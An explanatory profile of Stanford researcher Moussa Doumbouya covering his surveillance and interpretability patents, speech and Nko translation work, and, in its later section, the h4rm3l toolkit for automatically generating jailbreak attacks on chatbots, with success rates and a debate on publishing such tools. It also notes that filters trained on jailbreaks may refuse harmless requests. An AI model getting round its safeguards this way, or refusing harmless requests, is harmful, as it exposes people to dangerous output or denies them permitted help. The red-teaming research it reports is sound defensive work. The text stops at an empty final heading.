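# Moussa Koulako Bala Doumbouya: career and research from Guinea to Stanford

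## Who is Moussa Doumbouya, and how did he come to Stanford?

Moussa Koulako Bala Doumbouya is a Guinean-American computer scientist and a PhD student at Stanford University. His main field is natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with written and spoken language. He has built speech recognition and translation tools for West African languages, led the development of h4rm3l, a system that generates attacks on chatbots to test their safety, and designed neural networks that measure similarity according to a psychological theory. Before that, he spent about ten years as an engineer in American companies, half of that time in video surveillance.

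A neural network is a program built from layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text and answers requests in ordinary language. These methods need a lot of data, which is a problem for low-resource languages, those with little recorded, transcribed or translated material for training language software. Doumbouya speaks two such languages, Maninkakan and Susu, as well as French and English.

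Most public information about his career comes from his own CV and website, but other sources confirm some of it. Patent records link him to two of his employers, and the author note to his 2021 *Scientific American* opinion piece, *Why AI Needs to Be Able to Understand All the World’s Languages*, describes him as an AI researcher and computer science educator who studies how AI could best serve developing countries.

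### Ten years in industry

In 2008 Doumbouya earned an engineering diploma in computer science, which he equates in his CV with a bachelor's degree, from the École Supérieure d'Ingénierie en Sciences Appliquées (ESISA) in Fez, Morocco. His first jobs in the United States were in ordinary business software. At Libera in New York (2009–2011), he built case-management applications for government social-service agencies. He then moved to Massachusetts, where he worked on call-center and connected-vehicle systems at Agero (2011–2012) and bibliographic databases at EBSCO Publishing (2012–2013). His own account is the only source for these years.

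In 2013 he started as a senior cloud developer at VideoIQ, a video-analytics company that became part of the surveillance-camera maker Avigilon. By 2015 he was building face-analysis tools for investigators. From 2016 to 2018 he managed Avigilon's applied deep learning (many-layered neural networks) group, which worked on real-time surveillance and a product called Appearance Search.

Appearance Search is meant to save security staff the time of going through footage by eye, for example when a child gets lost in a large shopping mall. The example comes from *System and method for appearance search* (Butt, Chau and colleagues, 2020), US patent 10,726,312, which names Doumbouya as one of eleven inventors. Recognising and comparing objects in video takes a lot of computing power, so the system splits the work between a camera and a server, each running its own neural network. The camera's network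 picks out people or other objects, and the camera sends images of them to the server. The server's network turns each image into a "signature", a list of numbers that represents the object's appearance, and the system stores the signatures with the video.

To search, an operator selects a picture of the missing child. The second network computes a signature for that picture, and the software compares it with the stored signatures and shows the operator the images with the highest similarity scores. Because an image may contain several people, one version of the system measures its confidence in each image and cuts the low-confidence ones into single-object pieces before computing signatures. Another version saves space by deleting the extracted images and keeping only the coordinates that locate them in the footage.

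The patent lists eleven names, so it doesn't show how much of the design was his. The dates fit his account of leading research and development for the product, because Avigilon filed its first provisional application in December 2016 and the full one a year later, both while he was manager. He also gave a talk on video search for public safety at NVIDIA's GPU Technology Conference in 2017. Six of the eight granted US patents on his CV concern finding or following people and objects in surveillance systems. Doumbouya (2025), in *Research Statement*, cites those six as examples of large, mission-critical systems that would benefit from networks people can interpret. He wrote that years later, when he had such networks to offer, so it is weak evidence of what he thought at Avigilon.

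His next job, at Apple (2018–2019), was closer to research. He worked on explainable AI and on failure analysis for autonomous navigation, and built tools for inspecting and compressing neural networks. This work led to Apple's US patent 11,816,565, *Semantic coherence analysis of deep neural networks*, which lists Doumbouya first of four inventors. The patent is based on the idea that a network often learns more than its training task requires. For instance, a network trained to recognise faces may also have learned to tell roughly how old people are. That knowledge is in the intermediate layers, but the developers usually cannot see where.

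The method locates it by scoring whole layers. Some earlier techniques had looked at individual filters inside a layer, or had assumed that a straight boundary could separate one concept from another, and the inventors wanted to avoid both restrictions. The procedure runs like this:

1. Take a trained network and a set of examples labelled for a different concept, such as age group.
2. Feed the examples through the network and collect the numbers that one intermediate layer produces for each.
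3. Group those numbers into clusters, without looking at the labels.
4. Measure how far the clusters agree with the labels.

The last step scores each layer using mutual information. The score is H(labels) − H(labels | clusters), scaled by a normalising term, where H(labels) is the uncertainty about an example's label and H(labels | clusters) is the uncertainty that remains once its cluster is known. A layer scores high when its clusters match the age groups and lowest when they give no information about age.

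Apple also describes a second score that needs no clustering, under a name, "analysis of similarity", that comes from ecological statistics. It ranks every pair of examples by distance, the closest pair first, and computes

S = (r_b − r_w) / (M / 2)

where r_b is the average rank of pairs with different labels, r_w the average rank of pairs with the same label, and M the number of pairs. Take four faces, two young and two old, which make six pairs. If the two same-age pairs are the closest, their ranks average 1.5 and those of the other four pairs average 4.5, so S = 3/3 = 1, the maximum. The inventors lean towards this version because mutual information can shift with the shape of a layer, whatever the layer has learned, and because ranks allow comparisons between layers and even between networks. The granted claims, however, cover the clustering method.

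A developer can then build an age estimator without starting from scratch by training a small classifier on the best layer's output. Apple filed the patent application in February 2020, after the dates Doumbouya gives for his employment, and the patent office granted it in November 2023. The work is older, since he lists a 2018 talk on semantic coherence analysis at Apple's internal machine learning summit.

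### GNCode, Code in Place and the way to Stanford

Doumbouya's CV lists no employer between Apple and the PhD. The entries for that period are mostly teaching, plus some consulting in 2020 for PISA, the OECD's international assessment of school students.

In 2019 he and Lisa Einstein founded GNCode, which teaches computing in Guinea. Einstein had served there in the US Peace Corps and taught physics to more than 600 students in a rural village. According to Code in Place's podcast series on its volunteers, her students' eagerness to learn about computers led her to study computer science. By the time of the recording, she was a master's student in international policy and computer science at Stanford. Doumbouya was GNCode's lead instructor for high-school computer science from 2019 to 2021.

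GNCode adapted its course from CS Bridge, a Stanford programme that offers a complete introductory course at high-school level. The slides, assignments and lesson plans are free for teachers in other countries to adapt. CS Bridge's *Course-in-a-Box* page lists GNCode among the programmes that use the curriculum and names both founders. The Guinean version starts with basic computer skills, runs in French, and trains local teachers to lead small groups. Doumbouya lists seed and continuation grants from CS Bridge in 2020.

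The same year, when the pandemic closed campuses, the Stanford computer scientists Chris Piech and Mehran Sahami put a shortened version of the university's introductory programming class online for free, as Code in Place. Stanford News (2021) reported over 10,000 students in 120 countries. Volunteer "section leaders" made this scale workable by each taking a small group through the material alongside the Stanford lectures. Doumbouya was one of 908 section leaders in 2020, a figure given in The Stanford Daily's *A look at Code in Place*. He led sections again in 2021 and, by his own account, joined the core organising team that year. The podcast devoted an episode to him, on coding and teaching in Guinea. By its fourth edition in 2024, the course had reached about 30,000 learners, according to Stanford Engineering's *Stanford’s Code in Place introductory programming course offers a new model*.

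Piech connects most of these events. He is an associate professor of computer science (teaching) who grew up in Nairobi. In *Chris Piech*, he describes his research as machine learning to understand human learning. In early 2021, he, Doumbouya and Einstein published a paper on speech recognition using West African radio archives. Doumbouya now lists that paper under his early PhD work, although it came out some months before he began the PhD.

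There is good evidence that by the spring of 2021 Doumbouya was teaching in a Stanford course, using a Stanford curriculum in Guinea and publishing with a member of the Stanford faculty. It is less clear how one led to the next. Einstein may well have introduced him to Piech, since she and Piech had written a prize-winning paper on CS Bridge by June 2020. The teaching and the radio paper may well have helped Doumbouya win his place in the doctoral programme. Both are guesses from the dates. Piech did not become his PhD adviser, but the two kept working together, on a 2022 study of teaching by contrasting examples (again with Einstein) and on a 2024 paper about software that reads handwritten code.

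### The PhD

Doumbouya started his PhD in computer science in 2021 with two advisers, both senior figures in NLP with posts in linguistics and computer science. Christopher Manning founded the Stanford NLP Group and was early to apply neural networks to language. He has worked on word vectors (lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning) and neural translation, and his current topics include low-resource languages, according to the Stanford NLP Group's *Christopher Manning* page. Dan Jurafsky co-wrote *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, and is a MacArthur Fellow. Stanford University mentions the use of language technology in the social sciences and for social good in its short biography of him. Either man's interests would suit a student who arrived with a paper on Guinean radio, but how Doumbouya came to work with them is not documented.

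Doumbouya's CV lists two Stanford awards from 2021 to 2025, the P. Michael Farmwald Graduate Fellowship and the EDGE Fellowship. It also lists a 2024 fellowship with the International Strategy Forum, a programme of Schmidt Futures, former Google chief Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture. The CV lists two courses he assisted in that year: CS224N, the NLP class that Manning taught for more than two decades, and CS329H, on machine learning from human preferences.

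He also coauthored *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), one of the most widely read AI reports of 2021. It has more than a hundred authors, including Manning and Piech. The report introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that learns from broad data and that others then adapt to many tasks. LLMs are the best-known kind. The report's central concern was that when hundreds of applications rest on the same few models, a defect in one model passes into everything built on it.

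Doumbouya's part was probably in the chapter on education. It proposes radio archives as a source of training data for spoken language, which was the idea of his paper with Einstein and Piech. It also argues that models could teach through analogies and contrasts between languages. For example, a tutor might warn an English speaker learning Swahili that *nane*, which means eight, sounds like "nine". A diagram in the chapter shows speech, images, signs and text from several languages in one shared space, with links for similarities and differences, which is close to what Doumbouya went on to study with Piech. The chapter closely matches his research, but several people wrote it, so the match doesn't show who wrote which lines.

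Doumbouya gives the dates of his PhD as 2021–2027, and in late 2025 he called himself a fifth-year student on his website. In June 2026 he was not among the 34 graduates listed in Manning's *Christopher Manning and Ph.D. Students’ Dissertations*, nor was he among the alumni on Jurafsky's lab page, Stanford University's *dan's lab*, in April. He is therefore most likely in his sixth year in late 2026, with his thesis unfinished.

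## What did he build for speakers of West African languages?

Doumbouya's work on West African languages starts from an argument he made with Lisa Einstein and Chris Piech in *Scientific American* in 2021, that people without schooling need speech technology most and are the least likely to get it. When the three asked Aissatou, a woman from a village in Guinea, to save their numbers in her phone, she answered in Susu that she couldn't because she had never gone to school. About 700 million people cannot read, and most of them can do little more with a phone than answer it. A phone that responds to speech would help, but such phones respond to languages like English and French, which people without schooling have rarely learned. In 2021, Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa supported none of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages.

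The paper attributes the problem to small markets, developers who all speak the same few languages, and a lack of data. Of these, Doumbouya could address the lack of data.

### Speech recognition from radio archives

A speech recogniser normally learns from recordings with transcripts. In *Using Radio Archives for Low-Resource Speech Recognition*, Doumbouya, Einstein and Piech (2021) could find no speech datasets for Maninka, Pular and Susu, which about 10 million people speak. But Guinea has many radio broadcasts in these languages, and six stations donated their archives. The team took 17,091 random 30-second clips, 142 hours in total, in French and more than ten local languages. The clips have no transcripts, and many contain music, phone callers or background noise.

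The team used this audio to train a speech encoder, a neural network that turns sound into numerical features that other programs can use to recognise words or languages. They used Facebook's wav2vec training method, which needs no transcripts. The network receives part of a recording and must distinguish the sound that comes next from false candidates, which it can only do well by learning regularities of speech. The team trained it on two graphics cards, while Facebook had used sixteen.

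Recognising words still required a small set of labelled recordings. Forty-nine speakers recorded 10,083 clips for a voice-operated contact list in French, Maninka, Pular and Susu. The clips cover 20 utterances in each language: a wake word, seven commands such as "add a person", ten digits, "mom" and "dad". They also include 25 common Guinean first names, which brings the total across the four languages to 105 classes. A small second network learned to assign the encoder's features to one of these classes. To save a contact, a user says the wake word, asks to add someone, gives the name, reads out the number digit by digit and confirms with "yes".

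Doumbouya and his co-authors then replaced the radio encoder with Facebook's own, which had learned from 960 hours of clean English audiobooks. Recognition accuracy was 88.79% with Facebook's encoder and 88.01% with the radio encoder, a statistical tie because each figure has a standard error of more than 0.4 points. Both were far better than the 74.05% the network reached with a plain frequency analysis of the sound.

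Noisy local radio worked as well as English audiobooks for Maninka and Susu commands with about a seventh of the data, which supports the paper's main idea. But the equal performance also means that a developer who only wanted the contact list could have downloaded Facebook's encoder instead of using the radio recordings.

The case for local audio rests more on a different test, in which a network classified radio clips as Maninka, Pular or Susu. The radio encoder scored 79.09% and Facebook's scored 65.15%. The gap is large, but the test had only 84 clips, 28 per language. Each of ten random splits used 60% of the clips for training and 40% for testing, so each test involved about 34 clips and a single clip could move the score by three points. The clips also came from the same archives as the encoder's training audio, so some of its advantage may come from the stations' sound quality rather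 than the languages.

Doumbouya and his co-authors considered the recogniser ready for use in a contact-list assistant. They expected it to be more accurate in practice than in the test, because the wake word identifies the language and each step allows only a few answers. It would need to be much more accurate. The example number in the paper has nine digits. If the system recognised each digit with 88% accuracy and the errors were independent, it would get the whole number right only 32% of the time. To succeed nine times in ten, it would need almost 99% accuracy per digit. All the tests used recordings, so they don't show how well someone who cannot read could use the assistant.

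The system also has a tiny vocabulary. It can recognise "delete that" in Susu, but it cannot transcribe a Susu sentence. Doumbouya and his co-authors still described their models as the first speech recognisers for Maninka, Pular and Susu, and released the recordings, code and models for others to build on.

### Machine translation for Nko

Doumbouya's next project was about written language. The Manding languages, which include Maninka, Bambara, Mandinka and Dyula, have more than 40 million speakers in West Africa, who can generally understand each other. In 1949 Soulemana Kanté created Nko for them, as a right-to-left script and a shared literary standard. Doumbouya, Diané and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Translation for Nko*, compare its role to Modern Standard Arabic's among the Arabic dialects. Literacy associations teach it, and people use it in newspapers and on social media, but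 schools and universities mostly don't use it. The Nko Wikipedia had fewer than 2,000 articles in 2023, and the researchers hoped that translation software would help bring educational texts into the language.

No usable system existed, mainly because there was no large parallel corpus, a collection of sentences matched with their translations. Bambara, the best-supported Manding language, had some data, but the project's translators found that some of the "Bambara" entries were entirely in French and none had tone marks. Without those marks, a reader cannot tell the words for "bird", "belly" and "inside" apart.

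The team blamed such faults partly on the usual way of working, in which translators send files back and forth and lose track of individual sentences. They built a web application, Fria||el (pronounced "Friallel"), that follows each sentence separately:

1. One translator sees the sentence in several languages at once, for example English, French and Moroccan Arabic, and writes the Nko version.
2. A second translator approves or corrects it.
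3. A third does the same.
4. If either of them changed anything, a fourth translator makes a final check.

The software hands out the tasks and reassigns any left unfinished. It runs on phones and keeps working when the internet drops. Its interface is available in Nko.

Three native speakers translated the sentences: Baba Mamadi Diané, Solo Farabado Cissé and Djibrila Diané of Nko USA, an organisation in the Bronx. They worked from Cairo, New York and Banankoro in Guinea and met weekly by video. Between October 2022 and June 2023, the project produced 8,202 translations and 22,426 checks. The sentences came from two existing collections based on Wikipedia, FLoRes-200 and NLLB-Seed, so the Nko versions can be matched with translations in many other languages.

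In NLLB-Seed, the larger collection, the first check changed 48% of the sentences. The second and third each changed 35%, though the third made much smaller edits. There were four roles but only three people, so the team gave the two most experienced translators extra accounts. The person doing the last check must therefore often have worked on the same sentence before.

Members of the Nko community also donated texts they had already translated or written. The resulting corpus, nicolingua-0005, has 130,850 parallel segments and more than three million words of untranslated Nko. It includes a Quran translation, a dictionary, parts of the Guinean constitution and phrases from Camara Laye's novel *L'enfant noir*. Many of the parallel segments are very short. The Nko–French part averages fewer than three Nko words per segment, compared with about 30 in the NLLB-Seed translations. To keep the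 models from favouring short outputs, the team repeated the Nko–English NLLB-Seed data five times in training.

They trained eight translation models and scored them with chrF++, which compares a machine translation with a human one. It counts how many short character sequences, words and word pairs the two have in common. If P is the share of the machine's sequences that also occur in the human version, and R the share of the human version's sequences that the machine produced, the score is

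100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

with P and R averaged over sequences of different lengths. The formula gives R more weight, so leaving something out costs more than adding something superfluous. Identical texts score 100. Counting characters suits languages in which words take many forms, because a word with the wrong ending still earns partial credit.

The best model scored 30.83 from English into Nko and 29.13 in the other direction. Doumbouya and his coauthors call the results "quite modest", and small changes in punctuation or in Nko's diacritical marks could cause the models to make mistakes. The data is probably the lasting contribution. A better model can replace this one in a year or two, but it will still need Nko sentences to learn from and a test set to measure it.

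Doumbouya is the paper's first author, and his CV lists him as organiser of an Nko machine translation workgroup since 2021. The project depended just as much on the translators and on Friasoft, a software company in the Guinean town of Fria that donated many hours of engineering. Meta, whose translation research produced FLoRes-200 and NLLB-Seed, supported the project with an unrestricted research gift.

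### SMOL and CTC-DRO

In June 2024, Google Translate added Nko as one of 110 new languages. In *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate*, Caswell (2024) mentioned the active research community that develops technology for Nko but did not say whether Google had used that community's data.

A direct collaboration followed on *SMOL* (Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025), which released professional translations from English into more than a hundred languages with little data. Because translation is expensive, the Google researchers looked for the smallest set of sentences that would cover the most common English words. A program scored sentences from the web by their share of useful words, but it gave high scores to nonsense such as "Sell hand mood situation connect proper decision today spread true." The researchers therefore picked and edited sentences by hand from the program's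 suggestions. The final set had 863 sentences covering about 5,500 words. To cover more topics, they added up to 584 short documents per language, written by an LLM. Nko and Susu each got translations of the 863 sentences and 66 documents.

The first Nko translations from Google's agency were full of errors, and the team behind the 2023 paper translated everything again. Doumbouya is tenth of SMOL's twelve authors. The three Nko translators are also coauthors and probably did most of the retranslation, but the paper doesn't list individual contributions.

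Further training on SMOL raised the average chrF score of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash by a little over three points. chrF is a version of chrF++ that counts only characters. The gains were far larger for Nko, which rose from 0.2 to 17.7, and Susu, which rose from 11.3 to 29.1. At 0.2 the model was probably not producing real Nko at all, so much of the Nko gain may have come from learning to write the language.

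In his other collaboration from this period, Doumbouya returned to speech. *CTC-DRO* (Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) addresses a common weakness of multilingual speech recognisers, whose good average accuracy can hide very poor accuracy in some languages. Doumbouya is third of the six authors, and ICLR, a major machine learning conference, accepted the paper for 2026.

An existing remedy, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), gives each language a weight and raises it while the model's training error, or "loss", on that language is high, so that training focuses on the languages the model handles worst. For speech this often backfires, because the usual loss, CTC, grows with the length of a recording. In the paper's data, the Spanish clips were long, so Spanish got a large weight although it was already one of the best languages. A language whose loss is always the highest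 can end up with nearly all the weight, leaving the others with too little training.

CTC-DRO makes two changes. It computes each language's loss on batches of about the same total duration, roughly 50 seconds, so long clips no longer distort the comparison. It also slows the growth of weights that are already large. If q is a language's weight and L its loss, each update multiplies q by

exp(ηL / (q + α))

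and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Here η sets the step size and α the amount of smoothing. Group DRO uses exp(ηL), without the division. Suppose there are two languages whose losses stay at 3 and 1. Under group DRO the first language's weight climbs towards 1 and the second's falls towards 0. With CTC-DRO and α = 0.1, the weights settle at 0.8 and 0.2, so the harder language gets more attention but the easier one keeps some.

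The tests of CTC-DRO covered five sets of six languages and used two large pretrained speech models. In the main tests, each language had one hour of training data. CTC-DRO lowered the error rate of the worst-performing language in every set and gave the best average in 13 of 14 comparisons. Group DRO raised the worst-performing language's error rate in half of the comparisons. The biggest improvement was for Cantonese in a test with extra training data, where the share of wrong characters fell from 97.2% to 51.4%, a relative reduction of 47.1%. Average error fell by up to 32.9%.

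Even after that improvement, the Cantonese transcripts would be useless in practice. With 18 languages instead of six, and equal data for each, the gain for the worst language shrank to about 9%. The five main sets include Southern Ndebele and Southern Sotho but no West African language, so they don't show whether the method would help Maninka or Susu. It plausibly would, since models trained for good average accuracy tend to perform poorly on languages like these.

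### How well do current systems handle these languages?

SMOL, from early 2025, gives the best direct comparison, covering translation from English into Nko, Susu and Fulfulde. The Fulfulde scores are only a rough guide to Pular, a related Fula language spoken in Guinea. The comparison has no separate entry for Maninka.

| System (chrF, higher is better) | Nko | Susu | Fulfulde |
|---|---|---|---|
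| Google Translate | 19.1 | 34.6 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 17.2 | 20.7 | 25.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.1 | 26.1 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

These are poor scores. Google Translate reached 65.3 for Swahili in the same comparison. The Nko scores can't be compared directly with the 2023 model's 30.83, because the measures differ and the test texts may too. The LLMs in the table date from 2024 and early 2025. The models of late 2026 are much stronger in general and may well translate Nko and Susu better.

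Nko text is expensive to process even with a model that handles the language well, because it takes many more tokens than English. Tokens are the chunks of characters, drawn from a fixed vocabulary, in which LLMs process text, and companies usually charge by the token. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) counted the tokens needed for the same sentences in different languages. With GPT-5's tokenizer, the typical African language in the study needed 1.88 times as many tokens as English, but Nko needed 8.92 times as many. A developer would therefore pay almost nine times as much to process the same content in Nko as in English, and users would wait longer for answers. The model's context window would also hold only about 11% as much text. The Nko sentences probably come from Doumbouya's 2023 project, since Somide used an extended version of FLoRes-200 and the original had no Nko.

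The closest evidence on speech recognition comes from Bambara. In *Where Are We at with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?*, Diallo, Diarra and colleagues tested 37 systems on an hour of professionally recorded text from Mali's constitution. The best had a word error rate of 46.76%. Several well-known multilingual models scored above 100%, which can happen when a system adds words that nobody spoke. Legal language is hard, and everyday speech might give different results, but the recording conditions were nearly ideal. Maninka has had less attention from developers, so it is unlikely to fare better, but the two languages are close enough that Bambara data could help. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) suggests the same kind of transfer from Bambara to Mandinka, another Manding language.

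Newer systems at least cover many more languages. Meta's open speech recogniser, Omnilingual ASR, handles more than 1,600, and for 78% of them it gets fewer than one character in ten wrong. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) lists Pulaar, a close relative of Pular, and several other Fula varieties. But the 78% figure is calculated across all the languages, and a Guinean language could easily be in the other 22%.

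More speech data is also becoming available in nearby Senegal. In October 2026, AI Hub Senegal, the French embassy and the group Vie Publique Sénégal presented a project in Dakar based on 210 hours of open voice recordings in Wolof, Pulaar and Serer, allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026) reported. The recordings are about one and a half times the size of the radio corpus that Doumbouya and his colleagues released in 2021.

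## How did he come to work on the safety of language models, and what has he said about it?

Doumbouya's earliest known public statement about safety is in the opinion article he wrote with Einstein and Piech, which *Scientific American* published on 1 February 2021. The article is mostly about access to technology, but in one paragraph the three wrote that speakers of unsupported languages who get online lack the automated content moderation and other safeguards that speakers of major languages have. They gave Myanmar as an example of where unmoderated posts can deepen social divisions and amplify people who stoke violence. They also argued that designers from rich Western countries who don't know the local languages and cultures are badly placed to predict or prevent such harm.

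The paragraph is about harm from what other people post. It doesn't mention chatbots, and it came almost two years before ChatGPT. Doumbouya is one of its three authors. According to the author note, Einstein's career has focused partly on reducing harm from new technologies, so the paragraph may be hers as much as his. But he also gave a talk with almost the same title at a Stanford workshop that year. His next known work on safety appeared three and a half years later.

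### h4rm3l

In August 2024, Doumbouya and seven co-authors posted the preprint *Automated Redteaming with h4rm3l, a Language of Jailbreak Attacks*. A revised version appeared at ICLR in 2025. Doumbouya is the first author, and his advisers Jurafsky and Manning are the last two. The second author, Ananjan Nandi, also worked on CTC-DRO, and the third, Gabriel Poesia, had worked with Doumbouya on the 2022 study of teaching by contrasting examples.

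Doumbouya has given no public reason for turning to safety. The h4rm3l preprint gives only a scientific motive, which is that there were no adequate benchmarks for measuring how well LLMs resist producing harmful content. In his 2025 research statement, he says he led the development of h4rm3l, but not why he started it.

Companies train LLMs to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a request reworded so that the model answers anyway. Red-teaming means testing a system by looking for ways it fails. Earlier automated red-teaming relied largely on fixed lists of test prompts. These lists go out of date because people keep finding new jailbreaks, and a developer can fix every weakness on a list and still release an unsafe model.

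h4rm3l was meant to replace these lists with two things. One is a notation for writing jailbreaks down in a form that people can read and other researchers can run again. The other is a toolkit that generates new tests for a particular model and scores the model's answers automatically.

In *h4rm3l*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2025) report 2,656 successful new jailbreaks against six models, with success rates above 90% on some of the models. The six, all in use in 2024, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3. Newer models have since replaced them all, so the percentages don't apply to the chatbots of late 2026.

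Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues explain in *Datasheet*, the document that accompanies the release, that they counted a jailbreak among the 2,656 successful ones if its estimated success rate on its target was above 40%. They based the estimate on only five harmful requests, so the jailbreak had to work on at least three. One that really works 30% of the time would pass by luck about one time in six. Since the team generated 15,891 jailbreaks, the 2,656 probably include a fair number of weak ones.

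The benchmark combined 90 of the best generated jailbreaks with 23 already known ones and tried each on 50 harmful requests, which produced 5,650 answers per model. Another LLM judged whether each answer was harmful, and the team found that its judgments agreed closely with people's.

The results for Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet can't be compared with those for the other four models, because Anthropic noticed the harmful output from the experiments and put extra safety filters on the team's account before the benchmark. Even with those filters, the generated jailbreaks reached success rates of 82% on Haiku and 44% on Sonnet.

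Another result supports the argument against fixed lists better than the percentages do. Jailbreaks generated for one model often worked poorly on others, although they worked well on the two OpenAI models. A list of jailbreaks collected on one model can therefore make another look safer than it is. The benchmark's 113 jailbreaks are themselves a fixed list, made for models that are now out of date. The toolkit should stay useful longer, since researchers can use it to generate jailbreaks for new models.

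### The dispute over publishing such tools

Attackers can also use the toolkit on a new model. The team released it with all the generated jailbreaks and the answers from the benchmark, and explained why in an ethics statement. Doumbouya and colleagues describe h4rm3l as solely defensive, intended for finding weaknesses, developing safety features and comparing models. They present publication as a form of disclosure that lets developers fix the problems. They acknowledge that people could misuse the toolkit, strongly discourage this, and promise to respond to concerns and update the guidelines for its use.

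They also warn that a safety filter trained on the generated jailbreaks might refuse harmless requests, perhaps because those requests superficially resemble jailbreaks. The team had not fully measured this effect and advised users to monitor their systems for it.

The appeal to use h4rm3l responsibly is not binding. The team chose the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material with almost no conditions.

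Cybersecurity researchers have argued for decades about how to publish work that attackers can use. Their usual answer is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to respond and then publishes. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacks and defences to see whether language researchers follow this practice. Just over half had no discussion of ethics, 37% mentioned misuse, and none reported coordinated disclosure. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the affected companies 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper.

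h4rm3l is not in their sample, which came from a different set of publications. By their standards, it does better than most on discussing misuse and, like most, comes with working code, but it falls short on advance notice. The ethics statement doesn't mention any warning to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta before publication. The team may have sent one without reporting it. Anthropic did notice the experiments, but spotting harmful output on an account is not the same as receiving a description of the weakness behind it.

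It is debatable how much a warning would have helped. Lent and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure, which is a good reason to give companies a head start. But they point out that developers can't fix a language model by changing a line of code, and that retraining one may be too expensive. Meta also had no way to repair the copies of Llama 3 that people had already downloaded. And since h4rm3l generates new jailbreaks, a company that blocked the published ones would still have been exposed to others.

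A warning would still have given OpenAI and Anthropic time to add filters against the published jailbreaks. The file containing the benchmark's jailbreaks has the date 4 June 2024 in its name, about two months before the preprint. If the team had written to the companies then, it could have come close to the 60-day minimum without delaying the paper.

The argument for releasing the code is stronger. Lent and colleagues reject secrecy as a defence because it is hard to maintain and gives a false sense of security. They argue that determined attackers will find the time to rebuild a tool from a published description, while busy defenders benefit more from having working code. This is persuasive about skilled attackers, but less so about people who could run a finished tool without being able to build one, and LLMs may be making that group more dangerous. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science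 Artefacts* (2026) raises the possibility that malicious users could use LLMs to plan harmful uses of published research tools, such as making deepfakes with video generators.

The h4rm3l ethics statement doesn't mention consulting outsiders before release, though there was a precedent for doing so. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that before releasing their own red-teaming data, Anthropic researchers consulted academic experts and representatives of three companies that were deploying language models, who generally thought the release would help on balance. The paper also notes a case that weighed against release, in which an independent developer had used a public dataset of 4chan posts to build a model called GPT-4chan.

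The decision to publish seems defensible, though the lack of any reported warning is its weakest point. This is a judgment about plausible effects. Lent and colleagues studied what researchers write about ethics and disclosure, not how often attackers use the tools that researchers release.

### How later researchers have used it

Other researchers have cited h4rm3l, but few appear to have engaged with it closely. *Recent advancements in LLM Red-Teaming*, an October 2024 survey, describes it in one sentence without criticism. *Paper2Skill* (2026), on turning jailbreak research into reusable safety tests, still cited it in November 2026.

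The clearest case of reuse comes from Stanford. AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank* collects the individual questions, answers and scores behind 270 AI benchmarks, and h4rm3l's results are one entry. The entry marks the original data as "gated", which usually means that users have to request access or accept conditions. The datasheet describes a less restrictive release, and it is unclear who added the restriction or when.

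There appears to be no published critique of h4rm3l itself, but some criticisms of the field apply to it. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable scoring can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. h4rm3l's five-request estimates are an example of small datasets, and the extra filters on the Claude models are an example of inconsistent methods. Its scoring is easier to check than that of many such projects, because the team released each answer with the judging model's verdict and explanation.

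Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found serious shortcomings. They want designers to state what a benchmark can and can't measure, and to connect its scores to real-world risks. h4rm3l's success rates measure how often a model gave an answer that counted as harmful, but not how much damage anyone could do with it. Some of the answers may contain little that a web search wouldn't find.

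The benchmark also leaves out the people Doumbouya wrote about in 2021. Its 50 harmful requests are in English, so the results don't show how safe the models were for someone writing in Susu or Maninka. This gap is common. Lent and colleagues found English in 97% of the 80 papers they examined and a truly low-resource language, Tibetan, in only one. They argue that poor protection in such languages now endangers everyone, because attackers can exploit it. They also want researchers to seek consent from a language's speakers before using it in security tests, although they recognise that waiting could leave those speakers exposed for longer.

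Other researchers have started to fill the gap. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and its references include LSR, a safety benchmark for low-resource West African languages. Doumbouya speaks two of Guinea's languages and has led a red-teaming project, so he would be well placed to do similar work on Guinean languages, but his CV lists no such study.

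### His views on AI safety

Doumbouya lists AI safety among his research interests on his CV, but only one of the eight publications there, h4rm3l, is mainly about it, and none of his five invited talks is. On his website, he mentions AI safety alongside translation, speech recognition and education as areas of recent work.

Doumbouya comes closest to stating a general view on safety in his research statement, where he argues that neural networks people can't interpret hide biases and failures that can cause harm at scale. He hopes more interpretable networks would let developers find and correct the features behind harmful behaviour. He says preliminary experiments support this idea but gives no results. This approach differs from h4rm3l, which tests a model from the outside and requires no knowledge of how it works.

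He does not appear to have taken a public position on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), on whether AI could cause human extinction, or on how governments should regulate it. His known position is limited to these papers and statements. Working with his advisers and his co-authors on the 2021 foundation models report doesn't show that he shares their views.

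## What is his research on similarity and teaching about?

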